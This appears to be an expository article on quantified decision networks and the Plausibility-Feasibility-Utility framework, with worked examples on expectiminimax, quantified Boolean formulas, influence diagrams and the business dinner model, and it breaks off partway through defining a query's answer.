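# Quantified decision networks: one query language for cooperative choice, adversarial choice and chance

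## Choice, opposition and chance as three ways to settle a variable

A quantified decision network is a mathematical model of a situation in which several parties and chance together determine an outcome. It consists of variables and small functions that link them. Some functions give probabilities, some state which choices are allowed, and others give utilities, numbers that measure how good an outcome is for the decision maker. A query on the network is an ordered list with one operator for each variable. The operator is a maximum if the decision maker or a partner picks the value, a minimum if an opponent picks it, and a probability-weighted sum if chance does. Working through the list gives the value of the query, a single number, and a plan of action. The subject belongs to decision theory and game theory and draws heavily on logic. Its fullest statement is the Plausibility-Feasibility-Utility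 (PFU) framework, which Pralet, Verfaillie and Schiex (2007) set out in *An Algebraic Graphical Model for Decision with Uncertainties, Feasibilities, and Utilities*.

### Expected utility and game trees

In decision theory, a lottery is a list of possible outcomes, each with a probability pᵢ and a utility uᵢ, where the probabilities add up to 1. Its expected utility is the sum Σ pᵢuᵢ. Helmert (2025) gives the example, in the lecture course *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, of a buyer who can afford one share. Bellman Inc. will gain 2 with probability 0.3, gain 1 with probability 0.6 and gain nothing with probability 0.1. Markov Tec. will gain 4 with probability 0.2, gain 2 with probability 0.3 and lose 1 with probability 0.5. The expected gain is 1.2 for Bellman and 0.9 for Markov, so a buyer who maximises expected utility buys Bellman.

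Now suppose somebody could choose the price changes. If a friend of the buyer chooses them, Markov is worth 4 and Bellman 2, so the buyer should take Markov. If an enemy chooses them, Markov is worth −1 and Bellman 0, so the buyer should take Bellman. The right purchase depends on who or what settles the price changes, even when the possible outcomes are the same.

A game tree extends this to events that follow one another. Each inner node of the tree is a point at which somebody chooses or chance intervenes, each branch is one possible result, and each leaf carries the utility of the whole path that leads to it. Take a trader who picks a pitch for the day, the town square or the beach. The weather then turns out dry (probability 0.6) or wet (0.4). Last, a rival who has seen both the pitch and the weather sets up near the trader or far away, and wants the trader's profit to be as low as possible.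 The tree has three levels and eight leaves:

| Pitch | Weather | Profit, rival near | Profit, rival far | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | dry | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Square | wet | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Beach | dry | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| Beach | wet | −4 | 0 | −4 |

Evaluation starts at the leaves and works back to the root. The rival moves last, so each of the four lowest inner nodes takes the minimum of its two leaves. The last column of the table lists these minimums. Each weather node then takes a weighted average: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6 for the square, and 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × (−4) = 2.6 for the beach. The trader chooses at the root, which takes the maximum, 4.6, so the trader should go to the square.

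This procedure is called expectiminimax. Helmert states that the maximising player gets at least the root value in expectation however the opponent plays, and exactly that value if the opponent plays perfectly. In the example, a careless rival who always sets up far away leaves the trader with 5.6 on average instead of 4.6.

If the rival is instead a business partner, the lowest nodes take maxima instead of minima. The square is then worth 5.6 and the beach 6.6, so the trader should go to the beach. If a coin toss decides whether the other stall is near or far, the square is worth 5.1 and the beach 4.6, so the square is again the better choice.

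Backward evaluation also produces a policy, a rule for each decision variable that maps what has been observed to a choice. The trader's policy is a single choice, because the trader chooses before observing anything. The rival's policy covers four cases, and in this example the choice is "set up near" in all of them. A trader who waited for the weather could follow a rule that depends on it, such as "beach if dry, square if wet".

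### Local functions, combination and elimination

A tree over twenty two-valued variables has 2²⁰ leaves, a little over a million, and each needs a utility. Most problems don't require listing them all, because the quantities involved depend on only a few variables at a time. A local function is a function of such a small group of variables, which is called its scope. The 2007 paper uses the term "scoped function". If the twenty variables form a chain and each local function links two neighbours, nineteen tables of four entries, or 76 numbers, describe the whole problem.

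The trader's eight profits come from two local functions. T(pitch, weather) gives the takings before competition, which are 6 in dry weather and 5 in wet weather on the square, and 12 and 1 on the beach. R(pitch, rival) gives the effect of the rival, which is −1 when the rival is near and 0 when the rival is far on the square, and −5 and −1 on the beach. A third local function, P(weather), gives the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

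What follows uses only two operations, combination and elimination. Combination merges local functions, entry by entry, into one function over all their variables. The operator depends on what the functions represent. Pralet and colleagues multiply independent probabilities, add gains and costs, and join constraints with a logical "and". Elimination removes a variable. To eliminate x from a function φ with an operator such as max, min or sum, one fixes the values of the other variables, lists the values that φ takes as x runs through its domain, and applies the operator to that list. The result depends only on the other variables. The operator must be associative and commutative so that the order of the list makes no difference.

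With these two operations the trader's tree becomes one line:

$$\max_{\text{pitch}} \; \sum_{\text{weather}} \; \min_{\text{rival}} \; P(\text{weather}) \times \big( T(\text{pitch},\text{weather}) + R(\text{pitch},\text{rival}) \big)$$

The operators on the left form the prefix, which is read from left to right as a sequence of events and computed from right to left. Eliminating the rival changes only R, since neither of the other functions depends on the rival, and leaves −1 for the square and −5 for the beach. Average takings are 5.6 on the square and 7.6 on the beach. Adding these values gives 4.6 for the square and 2.6 for the beach, as before, and the maximum is 4.6. This method avoids building the table of eight profits. That makes little difference in this small example, but the same shortcut makes larger networks manageable.

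### "There exists" and "for all"

Logic expresses choice with "there exists" (∃) and opposition with "for all" (∀). A quantified Boolean formula (QBF) binds each of its variables, which are either true or false, with one of these quantifiers. If false is ordered below true, as 0 is below 1, the maximum of a set of truth values is true exactly when at least one of them is true, and the minimum is true exactly when all of them are. So ∃ eliminates a variable by taking the maximum over its two values, and ∀ eliminates it by taking the minimum.

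Pralet works an example in the thesis *A generic algebraic framework for representing and solving sequential decision making problems*:

$$\exists x\, \forall y\, \exists z \; (x \lor y) \land (y \lor \lnot z) \land (\lnot y \lor z) \;=\; \max_x \min_y \max_z \; (x \lor y) \land (y \lor \lnot z) \land (\lnot y \lor z)$$

The last two brackets are both true only if z equals y. Whoever picks z sees y first and can copy it. The first bracket fails only if x and y are both false, so x should be true. The formula is true because the policy "set x to true, then give z the value of y" satisfies all the brackets whatever y is. The survey *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) describes this as a game in which a first player chooses the "there exists" variables and a second player chooses the "for all" variables, in the order of the prefix. The formula is true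 if and only if the first player has a winning strategy.

Chance enters once one writes true as 1 and false as 0, because truth values then have averages. Stochastic satisfiability (SSAT) adds a random quantifier, under which a variable is true or false with probability ½ each, and the value of a formula becomes the probability that it comes out true under the best policy. Pralet's second example shows the difference this makes. The formula is y ∧ (x ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬z), with "there exists" on x and z. The two brackets hold whenever z is the opposite of x, which the player can always arrange, so everything hangs on y. Under "for all" the value is 0, since an opponent sets y to false. Under the random quantifier it is 0.5. If the player controls y as well, it is 1. (A later extension, XSSAT, allows "there exists", "for all" and the random quantifier in one formula.)

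### Influence diagrams

Decision analysts also reached a similar expression. An influence diagram (Howard and Matheson, *Influence diagrams*, 1984) is a directed acyclic graph that represents a single decision maker's problem. Each chance node has a table of probabilities conditional on its parents. The parents of each decision node are the things the decision maker has observed before deciding. Each utility node has a function of its parents, and the values of these functions add up to the total utility. It is also standard to assume that the decisions come in a fixed order and that the decision maker remembers all earlier observations.

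Write d₁, …, dₙ for the decisions in order, I₀ for the chance variables observed before the first decision, Iₖ for those observed between dₖ and dₖ₊₁, and Iₙ for those that remain unobserved when the last decision falls. The best achievable expected utility is

$$\sum_{I_0} \max_{d_1} \sum_{I_1} \cdots \max_{d_n} \sum_{I_n} \; \Big( \prod P(\text{chance variable} \mid \text{parents}) \Big) \times \Big( \sum U \Big)$$

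Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer (2013), in *From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees*, derive the alternation of maxima and sums by reasoning backward from the last decision. Everything observed by then is fixed, so the best choice maximises the sum, over the still unobserved variables Iₙ, of the probability of Iₙ given the past times the utility. The resulting maximum is a function of what was known at that point, and the decision before it maximises the expected value of that function, and so on back to the first decision. This gives a nested formula with a conditional probability in front of each inner maximum. A decision cannot affect what was observed before it, so the probability in front of a maximum does not depend on the decision being maximised. Since probabilities are also never negative, that factor can move inside the maximum without changing which choice is best. There it multiplies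 the next conditional probability, which gives a joint probability by the chain rule. Once every factor has moved, the formula has all its maxima and sums on the left and all the local functions on the right.

Pralet illustrates the formula with Mr Holmes, who worries about burglars and has an alarm at home. He can phone a neighbour to ask whether the alarm is ringing, but the call costs him a contract worth €1,000. He can then call the police. A police call without a burglary costs €500, and a burglary without a police call costs €2,000. The query is

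$$\max_{\text{phone}} \; \sum_{\text{reply}} \; \max_{\text{police}} \; \sum_{\text{burglary, earthquake, alarm}} (\text{probabilities}) \times (\text{utilities})$$

The neighbour's reply is to the left of the police decision because Holmes hears it before he decides. The burglary, the earthquake that might also set off the alarm, and the alarm itself are to the right because he observes none of them. A burglary has probability 0.01. If Holmes does not phone the neighbour, he learns nothing, and his expected loss is 0.99 × 500 = €495 if he calls the police and 0.01 × 2,000 = €20 if he doesn't. Phoning the neighbour costs €1,000 whatever the reply. He should therefore call neither, and the value of the query is −€20.

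### One expression for all of them

Each of these problems has the same shape, a prefix of operators in front of a combination of local functions. In ordinary satisfiability, where one asks whether any assignment makes a formula true, every operator is a maximum. Quantified Boolean formulas mix max and min, while influence diagrams and SSAT mix max and sum. The trader needs all three. The central idea of the PFU framework is to admit any such mixture:

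$$\text{prefix of } \max, \min \text{ and } \textstyle\sum \;\; \Big[ \big( \prod P_i \big) \times \big( \sum U_j \big) \Big]$$

The full form also has local functions that rule out forbidden choices, and it allows other ways of measuring uncertainty than probability.

The functions and the prefix are separate, so one description of a situation can serve several queries. In Pralet, Schiex and Verfaillie's slides *Quantified cost functions for reasoning under uncertainty*, a treasure hunter, John, and his companion, Peter, listen at doors before John opens one. If John trusts Peter, the query takes a maximum over the door at which Peter listens. If John suspects that Peter is a traitor and lets him pick first, that maximum becomes a minimum and moves to the front of the prefix. The probabilities and utilities stay the same. The slides describe max and min here as an optimistic or a pessimistic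 attitude towards a decision. The minimum therefore represents John's assumption about Peter, whose real aims may differ. If Peter wants neither to help nor to harm John but has a goal of his own, the situation needs another model, such as the multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), in which each agent has its own utilities.

### How the pieces came together

The game-tree procedure, expectiminimax, is the oldest of these methods. Donald Michie proposed it in 1966, according to Saylor Academy's *Assumptions Underlying Minimax Approach*. Howard and Matheson (2005) write in *Influence Diagram Retrospective* that influence diagrams followed in the mid-1970s and replaced what they call awkward manipulations of decision trees. For influence diagrams, Pralet and colleagues cite the 1984 publication.

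*Games against nature* (Papadimitriou, 1985) extended the logical approach to include chance. As Feigenbaum explains it, a player argues for a claim over many rounds, as in the game behind a quantified Boolean formula, but the opponent only tosses fair coins, and the player must win with probability at least ½. Papadimitriou proved that the two kinds of game are equally hard as classes of computational problems, although a coin might seem easier to play against than a clever adversary. SSAT comes from the same paper. *The complexity of stochastic games* (1992) analyses games on graphs that combine all three operators, as max, min and average vertices.

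Around 2000, constraint satisfaction, which generalises Boolean formulas to variables with more than two values, quickly went through the same steps. Pralet and colleagues list Littman, Majercik and Pitassi's extended SSAT (2001), then Bordeaux and Monfroy's quantified constraint problems and Walsh's stochastic ones (both 2002). Each had its own notation and, mostly, its own algorithms. General algebraic treatments already existed, but the best known, valuation algebras, allowed only one operator for combining functions and one for eliminating variables. Valuation networks, a relative of influence diagrams, could mix maxima and sums but could not eliminate variables by minimum, so they could not represent opponents. Pralet, Verfaillie and Schiex published a short version of their framework in 2006 and the full one in 2007. It has separate operators for combining probabilities, combining utilities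 and joining the two, and it allows min in the prefix as well as max and sum.

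## The network: variables, probabilities, permitted choices and utilities

Everything to the right of a prefix comes from the network. Pralet and colleagues define a PFU network as a tuple of five items:

$$\mathcal{N} = (V, G, P, F, U)$$

V is a finite set of variables, each with finitely many values. G is a directed acyclic graph that shows which variables depend on which. P, F and U are sets of local functions. P contains the probabilities, or another measure of uncertainty in their place. F contains the feasibility functions, which return true or false to show which choices are permitted. U contains the utilities.

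### Variables and components

The variables in V are either decision variables, which an agent controls, or environment variables, which no agent controls directly. "Agent" here means only someone who cooperates fully or opposes fully. If a person's behavior is uncertain, the network represents their choices as environment variables with probabilities.

Conversely, in a Markov decision process, a model in which a state changes step by step in response to actions, the initial state may come without probabilities. Pralet and colleagues then class it as a decision variable, although nobody decides it, and treat it as a parameter of the problem.

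Each node of G is a group of variables of one type, called a component. An arrow into an environment component means that the component's probabilities depend on the parent. An arrow into a decision component means that the parent limits which choices are permitted. Each function in P belongs to one environment component, and each function in F belongs to one decision component. These functions may use only the variables of their component and its parents. Utility functions may use any variables.

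Grouping helps when variables are correlated but have no natural order. For example, the colour of each pixel in an N × N image may depend on its four neighbours. If all pixels share one component, local functions of five variables are enough. If the modeller instead orders the pixels and makes each depend on earlier ones, the scope of the largest function grows in proportion to N.

### Probabilities depend on decisions, and permitted decisions on the environment

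In the treasure hunt from the previous section, what John is likely to hear depends on where he chooses to listen. In *Decision with uncertainties, feasibilities, and utilities*, the short version of the framework, Pralet, Verfaillie and Schiex put a treasure behind one of three doors and a gangster with a dog behind another. John hears the dog with probability 0.8 if he listens at the gangster's door, 0.4 if he listens at a door next to it, and 0 otherwise. The network therefore needs one probability distribution over the environment for each choice. The 2007 paper calls such a family of distributions a controlled distribution and writes it with a double bar, as P(environment ‖ decisions).

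The decisions themselves have no probabilities. If the gangster is behind door A, the chances of hearing the dog from A, B and C are 0.8, 0.4 and 0. These can add up to 1.2 because they belong to three different distributions, one for each door. Within each distribution, the probabilities of hearing and not hearing the dog must add up to 1.

Conversely, the permitted choices depend on the environment. A drone that is already flying cannot take off, and in Pralet's example nobody can switch on the light during a blackout. So F describes one set of permitted decisions for each state of the environment.

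A single graph can show both kinds of dependence as long as no decision influences an environment variable that in turn limits that same decision. Pralet and colleagues call this assumption undemanding. The drone model satisfies it if "flying now" and "flying a minute later" are separate variables. A single "flying" variable would create a loop, because taking off changes whether the drone is flying, which limits whether it can take off.

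With the graph in place, the large functions break up into small ones:

$$P(\text{environment} \,\|\, \text{decisions}) = \prod_{c} P(c \mid \text{parents of } c)$$

Here c runs over the environment components. The equation holds if each component is independent of everything that does not descend from it, once the values of its parents are known. This is the standard result for Bayesian networks, extended to groups of variables and to measures of uncertainty other than probability. Permitted choices factor in the same way, with "and" in place of the product. Conversely, if each component's local table is correct, the tables combine into a correct whole, so someone building a model does not need to run a global check.

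### Normalisation

"Correct one component at a time" means that each component meets a condition for every combination of its parents' values. For an environment component, the product of its functions must sum to 1 over the component's values. For a decision component, at least one combination of choices must satisfy all its rules.

Only the product of the functions has to meet the first condition. The treasure hunt, for example, uses two functions to describe the positions of the treasure and the gangster. One equals 1 if their doors differ and 0 if they are the same, and the other is a constant ⅙. Over the nine pairs of doors, the first function adds up to 6 and the second to 1.5. Their product adds up to 1 and gives each of the six pairs with different doors a probability of ⅙.

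The second condition rules out dead ends, where no choice is permitted. In the treasure hunt, John and Peter may not listen at the same door, and door A is locked, but these rules still leave permitted choices. If all three doors were locked, the network would be invalid until the modeller added an option such as "open nothing".

In constraint problems, the question is often whether any solution exists. If the constraints went into F, the second condition would already guarantee one, so they have to go into U, as utilities with the values true and false. A constraint problem is then a network (V, G, ∅, ∅, U) in which every variable is a decision. A quantified Boolean formula uses the same kind of network with a different query. A Bayesian network is (V, G, P, ∅, ∅), and an influence diagram is (V, G, P, ∅, U).

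### Forbidden moves and bad moves

F is kept separate from U because some decisions may belong to an adversary. With a single decision maker, a rule could be expressed as an enormous penalty in U, since a maximiser never picks the penalised option if it has another. But as Pralet and colleagues point out, an adversary seeks a situation with infinitely negative utility, whereas it cannot reach an unfeasible one.

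Their 2007 paper illustrates this with a card game. Two players each have a jack, a queen and a king, which rank in that order. Player 1 plays a card x, player 2 replies with y, and player 1 plays z, again from all three cards. Neither player may play the same card the other has just played, so x ≠ y and y ≠ z. Player 1 wins if both x and z beat y.

Player 1 should open with the king. Player 2 may not copy it, so y is a jack or a queen, and a second king beats either. If player 1 opens with the queen, player 2 answers with the king and wins. If player 1 opens with the jack, any permitted reply beats it.

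The logical formula that gets this right treats the two players differently:

$$\max_x \min_y \Big( F_{xy} \rightarrow \max_z \big( F_{yz} \land U_{xy} \land U_{yz} \big) \Big)$$

F<sub>xy</sub> and F<sub>yz</sub> are the rules x ≠ y and y ≠ z, and U<sub>xy</sub> and U<sub>yz</sub> are the goals x > y and z > y. The rule on player 2's card joins the goal by implication, and the rule on player 1's last card joins it by "and". Here is what happens to player 1 under other treatments:

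| How the rules enter the formula | Opens with jack | Opens with queen | Opens with king |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | loses | loses | loses |
| By "and" for both players | loses | loses | loses |
| By implication for both players | wins | wins | wins |
| Implication for player 2, "and" for player 1 | loses | loses | wins |

With "and" for both, player 2 simply copies player 1's card. That breaks the rule, the whole conjunction becomes false, and the formula counts this as a defeat for player 1. With implication for both, player 1 cheats instead. Player 1 copies player 2's card at the end, and an implication with a false premise is true. (In this particular game the "and" in front of player 1's last card changes nothing, because a card that beats y cannot equal y. In general it is necessary.)

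People who translate board games into quantified Boolean formulas still have to deal with illegal moves. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) notes that disallowing a move by the player who controls the "for all" variables makes the formula false. One remedy, used in *Concise QBF Encodings for Games on a Grid (extended version)* (2023), is to add "there exists" variables that record whether White's move was legal. The move and the state of the board fully determine their values. In *Positional Games and QBF* (2020), if White makes an illegal choice, the encoding picks an arbitrary point for White and the game continues.

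The PFU framework instead marks forbidden choices with a special value ◊, called the unfeasible value. The truncation operator ⋆ is defined so that F ⋆ u equals u if F is true and ◊ if F is false. By convention, elimination operators ignore ◊, so max(◊, u) = u and min(◊, u) = u, while combination operators pass it on, so ◊ + u = ◊.

To see this with numbers, let player 1 earn one point for each card that beats y. The expression becomes

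$$\max_x \min_y \Big( F_{xy} \star \max_z \big( F_{yz} \star (U_{xy} + U_{yz}) \big) \Big)$$

After an opening king, the replies jack, queen and king are worth 2, 2 and ◊, and the minimum is 2. In the same order, the replies are worth 2, ◊ and 0 after an opening queen, and ◊, 1 and 0 after an opening jack, so both of these openings have the value 0. If −∞ replaced ◊, player 2 could copy any opening card, so all three openings would be worth −∞. Using +∞ instead would give the correct minimum, but player 1 would then want to cheat on the last move.

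Because ◊ works under both operators, the modeller can write the rules without knowing who will control which variable. For example, the rule that John and Peter listen at different doors stays the same whether or not John trusts Peter. Pralet and colleagues describe unfeasibility as absolute, holding for every decision maker, and utility as relative to one of them.

### The business dinner

In the paper's main example, Peter invites John and Mary, a divorced couple, to a business dinner because he wants them to invest in his company. One of them has to look after their child, so exactly one will come, John with probability 0.6 or Mary with probability 0.4. Peter can order fish or meat, and white or red wine, but the restaurant does not serve fish with red wine. John dislikes white wine and Mary dislikes meat, and a guest who dislikes the menu leaves. If John stays to the end, he invests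 $10,000, and if Mary does, she invests $50,000. John is also Peter's best friend, and Peter finds it unacceptable for John to come and then leave.

The network has six variables with two values each. Dish and wine are decision variables. The four environment variables are "John comes", "Mary comes", "John stays" and "Mary stays", where "stays" means present at the end. They form four components:

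| Component | Parents | Local functions |
|---|---|---|
| John comes, Mary comes | none | P₁: 0.6 if only John comes, 0.4 if only Mary comes, 0 otherwise |
| | | P₂: 1 if exactly one of them comes, 0 otherwise |
| Dish, wine | none | F₁: false for fish with red wine, true otherwise |
| John stays | both of the above | P₃: 0 if John stays without having come, 1 otherwise |
| | | P₄: 0 if John comes and then stays with white wine or leaves with red, 1 otherwise |
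| Mary stays | the same two | P₅: 0 if Mary stays without having come, 1 otherwise |
| | | P₆: 0 if Mary comes and then stays with meat or leaves with fish, 1 otherwise |

Three utility functions, measured in thousands of dollars, complete the network. U₁ is −∞ if John comes and leaves, and 0 otherwise. U₂ is 10 if John stays and 0 if not, and U₃ is 50 if Mary stays and 0 if not. The total utility is the sum of all three.

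These components follow two rules of thumb: causes come before effects, and variables that remain correlated when everything earlier is known share a component. Who comes to dinner affects who stays, so arrival comes first. John's and Mary's arrivals share a component because they are correlated without either clearly causing the other. For example, the two may have tossed a coin to decide who would babysit. Dish and wine share a component because the story does not specify which comes first.

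P₂ is redundant, since P₁ already gives 0 to the cases it excludes. Pralet and colleagues include it because plain constraints may help a solver work faster. They also point out that a standard influence diagram could not represent this dinner because it has no place for F₁, although extended versions do.

The six variables have 64 combinations of values. Only six are both permitted and possible, two for each of the three menus that the restaurant serves:

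| Menu | John comes (0.6) | Mary comes (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Meat, red wine | 10 | 0 |
| Meat, white wine | −∞ | 0 |
| Fish, white wine | −∞ | 50 |
| Fish, red wine | ◊ | ◊ |

Fish with red wine would suit both guests, but it is the only menu Peter cannot order. His best alternative depends on the query, for example on whether he knows who is coming.

The dinner example has three statements that look like prohibitions, and each belongs in a different set. John never stays when there is white wine, which is a fact about John, so it is a zero in P. The restaurant's rule is that nobody can order red wine with fish, so this is a "false" in F. John must not walk out, but he can, so this is −∞ in U. If the restaurant's rule were instead another −∞ in U, a hostile waiter who picked the wine after Peter had ordered fish for Mary would bring red, and the evening would be worth −∞. With the rule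 in F, the waiter can only bring white, Mary stays, and the evening is worth 50.

### Requirements on the operators

The dinner example uses ordinary addition and multiplication, which the general framework replaces with abstract operators. The framework calls any degree of uncertainty that serves as a probability a "plausibility". The operator ⊗ₚ combines plausibilities, and ⊕ₚ eliminates variables from them. ⊗ᵤ combines utilities, ⊗ₚᵤ weights a utility by a plausibility, and ⊕ᵤ aggregates the weighted utilities. In the dinner example, ⊗ₚ and ⊗ₚᵤ are multiplication, and the other three are addition.

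Plausibilities must form a commutative semiring, with operators ⊕ₚ and ⊗ₚ that follow the familiar rules of addition and multiplication, without subtraction or division. Both operators are associative and commutative, and their identity elements are 0ₚ for ⊕ₚ and 1ₚ for ⊗ₚ. Combining any plausibility with 0ₚ using ⊗ₚ gives 0ₚ, and ⊗ₚ distributes over ⊕ₚ. Plausibilities must also be ordered, with 0ₚ, which represents impossibility, as the lowest, and neither operator may reverse that order.

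Pralet and colleagues took this structure from earlier work by Friedman and Halpern, with one change to make computation easier. Friedman and Halpern define addition only where the result is still a probability. Suppose a variable has two equally likely values, under which some event has probability 0.6 and 0.8. The quickest way to compute the event's overall probability is 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.8) = 0.7, but the intermediate sum, 1.4, is not a probability. The PFU framework therefore allows any non-negative number as a plausibility, including numbers above 1.

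Much less is necessary for utilities. They need an order, and an associative and commutative operator with an identity element that stands for indifference.

Most of the conditions concern the link between the two:

$$
\begin{aligned}
q \otimes_{pu} (u \oplus_u v) &= (q \otimes_{pu} u) \oplus_u (q \otimes_{pu} v) \\
(q \oplus_p r) \otimes_{pu} u &= (q \otimes_{pu} u) \oplus_u (r \otimes_{pu} u) \\
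q \otimes_{pu} (r \otimes_{pu} u) &= (q \otimes_p r) \otimes_{pu} u \\
1_p \otimes_{pu} u = u, \quad & \quad 0_p \otimes_{pu} u = 0_u
\end{aligned}
$$

Here q and r are plausibilities, u and v are utilities, and 0ᵤ is the identity element of ⊕ᵤ. The third line covers lotteries whose prizes are lottery tickets. For example, a 0.5 chance of a ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.2 must be worth as much as a 0.1 chance of 100. The first line ensures that evaluating such a ticket and then weighting it gives the same result as weighting each of its prizes separately. A better outcome with the same plausibility must also never contribute less to the total.

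These conditions are needed because decisions come in sequence. Chu and Halpern had already generalised expected utility for a single decision, allowing a weighted utility to lie on a different scale from the utility itself. Ten successive decisions could then require ten scales and ten pairs of operators. Pralet and colleagues require one scale throughout, which makes their framework less general for a single decision but allows any number of steps.

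The last condition, 0ₚ ⊗ₚᵤ u = 0ᵤ, makes zero times −∞ equal 0 in the dinner example, so an unacceptable outcome that cannot occur does not affect the expected utility. Any positive probability times −∞ is −∞, so a menu that drives John away is as unacceptable if he comes with probability 0.0001 as if he comes with probability 0.6. A modeller who finds that too strict can use a large negative but finite utility instead.

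### Possibility degrees and surprise ranks

Several other theories of uncertainty meet the same conditions:

| Measure of uncertainty | Combine | Eliminate | Normalised if | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | × | + | the sum is 1 | sum of p × u |
| Possibility, pessimistic | min | max | the maximum is 1 | min of max(1 − p, u) |
| Possibility, optimistic | min | max | the maximum is 1 | max of min(p, u) |
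| Surprise ranks | + | min | the minimum is 0 | min of p + u |
| Possible or impossible, pessimistic | and | or | something is possible | "p implies u" in every case |

Possibility degrees run from 0 (impossible) to 1 (entirely possible), and several outcomes can have degree 1 at once. Utilities use the same scale. If dry weather has possibility 1 and utility 0.9, and wet weather has possibility 0.3 and utility 0.2, the pessimistic value is the smaller of max(1 − 1, 0.9) and max(1 − 0.3, 0.2), which is 0.7. An outcome with possibility 0.3 cannot lower the value below 0.7, however bad it is. The optimistic value is the larger of min(1, 0.9) and min(0.3, 0.2), which is 0.9.

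Surprise ranks, introduced by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, are whole numbers or ∞. Rank 0 means not surprising, higher ranks mean more surprising, and ∞ means impossible. One can read rank k as a probability of εᵏ for an infinitesimally small ε. This is why the operators are addition and minimum. Multiplying powers of ε adds their exponents, and the smallest exponent dominates a sum of such powers. Utilities work the same way, with 0 as the best value and ∞ as unacceptable. An outcome of rank 0 with utility 3 and an outcome of rank 1 with utility 0 together have the value min(0 + 3, 1 + 0) = 1.

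Conditioning carries over as well, so these measures can use the same graphs. Where probabilities need division, surprise ranks need subtraction.

### When an environment variable takes a minimum

For pessimistic possibilities, ⊕ᵤ is the minimum, so a query eliminates its environment variables by min, the operator that otherwise represents an opponent. Pralet and colleagues note that their definition allows this. A reader who finds a min in a prefix therefore has to check the variable's type in the network to tell whether it belongs to an adversary or to the environment.

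If every possibility degree is 0 or 1, then max(1 − p, u) equals u for a possible outcome and 1 for an impossible one. Since 1 is the top of the scale, impossible outcomes don't affect the minimum, which is the lowest utility among the possible outcomes. An adversary who may choose only among those outcomes would produce the same value. The two cases differ when degrees are intermediate, because an adversary's option is either permitted or not, while an outcome with possibility 0.3 cannot bring the minimum below 0.7.

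The last row of the table above also explains the card game. A true-or-false plausibility is combined with the utility by implication in the pessimistic version, as in the rule on player 2's card, and by "and" in the optimistic version, as in the rule on player 1's card. In both cases the excluded value becomes the identity element of the operator that follows, so it drops out. For an environment variable, the modeller knows in advance that this operator is ⊕ᵤ, and the condition 0ₚ ⊗ₚᵤ u = 0ᵤ removes impossible values automatically. Only decision variables need ◊, because the prefix may call for either max or min, which have different identity elements.

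### What does not fit

Some theories of uncertainty do not meet the conditions. Belief functions can give weight to a group of outcomes without dividing it among the members, as when a witness is fairly sure that one of two brothers committed a crime but has no idea which. In a PFU network, the plausibility of a group always follows from the plausibilities of its members. Purely ordinal preferences, which rank outcomes without any degrees, do not fit either. *Algebraic Markov Decision Processes* (Perny, Spanjaard and Weng, 2005), a closely related framework, also puts rewards in one semiring and plausibilities in another and compares policies by generalised expected utility. Pralet and colleagues expected that extending PFU networks to partially ordered utilities would cover this framework.

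There is only one order on utilities, which is the most important restriction when there are several agents. Modelling an agent with a separate goal, such as a restaurant that only wants to sell its fish, therefore requires another model.

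## The query: how a prefix is written, read and answered

The network for the business dinner describes the menus, the guests and the money at stake. It leaves open who orders, and what that person knows at the time. A query supplies both. Pralet and colleagues define it as a pair

$$Q = (\mathcal{N}, \text{prefix}), \qquad \text{prefix} = (op_1, S_1)\,(op_2, S_2) \cdots (op_k, S_k)$$

where 𝒩 is a network and each Sᵢ is a set of variables that the operator opᵢ eliminates. For example, (max, {dish, wine}) followed by a sum over the four guest variables means that Peter, or someone on his side, picks the menu before anyone knows who will come or stay.

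### Four conditions

A prefix must meet four conditions:

1. No variable appears twice.
2. A decision variable takes max or min. An environment variable takes ⊕ᵤ, the operator that aggregates weighted utilities, which for probabilities is the sum.
3. Any variable that the prefix leaves out is a decision variable. It then acts as a parameter of the problem.
4. If the graph has a directed path from a decision variable to an environment variable, or the other way round, the variable at the start of the path comes first in the prefix or is a parameter.

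The second condition rules out a sum over the door that John opens in the treasure hunt, because the network gives no probabilities for his choice.

The fourth rule puts causes before their effects. The menu influences who stays to the end of the dinner, so Peter cannot order after seeing who has stayed. Likewise, John cannot hear a dog at the door he has chosen before he chooses it. One can still calculate a value for a prefix that breaks this rule, but the result is meaningless. Suppose the gangster is behind door A, so that John hears the dog with probability 0.8 at A, 0.4 at B and 0 at C, and suppose John receives €1 whatever happens. If "John hears" comes before "John listens", the calculation uses the best door for each result separately. It adds 0.8 for hearing the dog (door A) and 1 for hearing nothing (door C), which gives a value of €1.80 for a guaranteed €1.

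Two environment variables may appear in either order, because people often observe an effect before its cause. Mr Holmes hears his neighbour's reply before he learns whether there was a burglary, and John hears the dog before he knows where the gangster is.

The rule also covers paths from the environment to a decision. If a blackout makes it impossible to switch on the light, the blackout must come before the switch in the prefix, so whoever controls the switch knows which choices are available.

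### Reading the operators and the order

A decision variable is marked max if the agent who controls it is assumed to be cooperative, and min if the agent is assumed to be adversarial. The variable's position in the prefix determines what the agent knows when making the decision. The agent knows the values of all variables to the left and none of those to the right.

The treasure hunt in the short version of the framework shows how this works. Pralet and colleagues first let Peter tell John what he has heard:

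$$\max_{\text{John listens, Peter listens}} \;\; \sum_{\text{John hears, Peter hears}} \;\; \max_{\text{door}} \;\; \sum_{\text{gangster, treasure}}$$

If Peter keeps it to himself, "Peter hears" moves to the right of John's choice of door:

$$\max_{\text{John listens, Peter listens}} \;\; \sum_{\text{John hears}} \;\; \max_{\text{door}} \;\; \sum_{\text{Peter hears, gangster, treasure}}$$

The local functions stay the same. A standard influence diagram represents what each decision-maker observes as arrows into the decision nodes, so a modeller has to redraw the diagram to change it.

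### The answer as a decision tree

There are two definitions of the answer to a query. The first follows a decision tree from left to right through the prefix. Let A stand for the values settled so far and R for the rest of the prefix. With probabilities, the definition is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Tree}(\varnothing,\, A) &= U(A) \\
\text{Tree}\big((\max, S)\,R,\; A\big) &= \max_{a \,\text{ allowed given } A} \; \text{Tree}(R,\; A a) \\
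\text{Tree}\big((\min, S)\,R,\; A\big) &= \min_{a \,\text{ allowed given } A} \; \text{Tree}(R,\; A a) \\
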